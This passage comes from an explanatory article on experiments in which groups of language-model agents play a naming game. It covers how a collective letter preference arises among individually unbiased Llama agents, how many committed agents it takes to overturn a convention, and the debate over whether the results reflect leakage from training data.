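The groups settled on some letters more often than others, sometimes because individual agents already preferred them. When the list contained the full alphabet, agents strongly preferred A before any meeting, and the group always settled on it. But when only Q and M were available, each model's groups settled on one letter more often than the other, even though none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference in its first choice.

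The researchers traced this effect in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. An agent that had matched in its first meeting repeated its letter 99% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97% of the time. Followed strictly, this rule could never lead a group to agreement. After a match neither agent changes, and after a mismatch the two trade letters, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement has to come from how agents respond to longer histories, and there the model treated the letters differently:

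| First meeting | Second meeting | Chance of returning to the letter played first |
|---|---|---|
| played M, saw Q | played Q, saw M | 85% (M) |
| played Q, saw M | played M, saw Q | 45% (Q) |

The two histories are identical except that the options are swapped, so an equivariant policy would have given the same percentage for both. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, and further meetings increased M's lead.

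The researchers describe this as a collective bias that arises among individually unbiased agents. The agents' first choices were unbiased, but each agent was already biased in how it responded to certain histories. Showing a single agent mirror-image memories could reveal this bias. A test with an empty memory misses it, so anyone who checks models only one at a time could overlook it.

The experiment also measured how many committed agents, which always used the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention. The share ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat. Overturning the favoured letter took more committed agents than overturning the other one. Comparisons between models need care because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others and their agents remembered three meetings instead of five.

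In groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, agreement on the weaker letter broke down even without committed agents, and the groups moved to the stronger letter. These agents therefore had only one stable convention, although the payoffs were symmetric.

### The objection from training data

Language models have probably seen descriptions of this kind of experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing published results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked what the setup resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that the best response to a successful move is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on a single action.

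Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a success, the simulation's code deletes every name except the matching one from an agent's list, which automatically makes further matches more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the naming-game experiments, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They accept that contamination is a serious problem for such research, but think it can't explain their results:

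- The updating rule is a standard part of the naming game. It treats all names alike, so it can't account for a preference between them.
- When asked, every model they tested took the game to involve two players. A model that locked in its first successful name would hinder agreement in a group, because different pairs start with different names.
- Committed minorities overturned conventions, and some Llama 3.1 groups switched by themselves. Agents that were acting out a known script should have kept the winning name.
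- The favoured names differed between models and between runs.

The second point is strong, and the arithmetic of trading letters supports it, since repeating what worked does not by itself lead a group to a shared convention. The third point rules out only a crude form of the objection. An agent could have learned from its training text to copy its partner after repeated failures, and a group of such agents would also give way to a stubborn minority.

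Training is best thought of as giving the models a rule for responding to experience, much like the one Shoham and Tennenholtz programmed into their agents. An agent can't predict from the rule which letter will win, so the group still has to break the symmetry. But the experiment is weak evidence that language models would invent such a rule in an unfamiliar situation. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing them on a completely new kind of game, though they concede that it would be hard to devise one that is both new to the models and worth studying.
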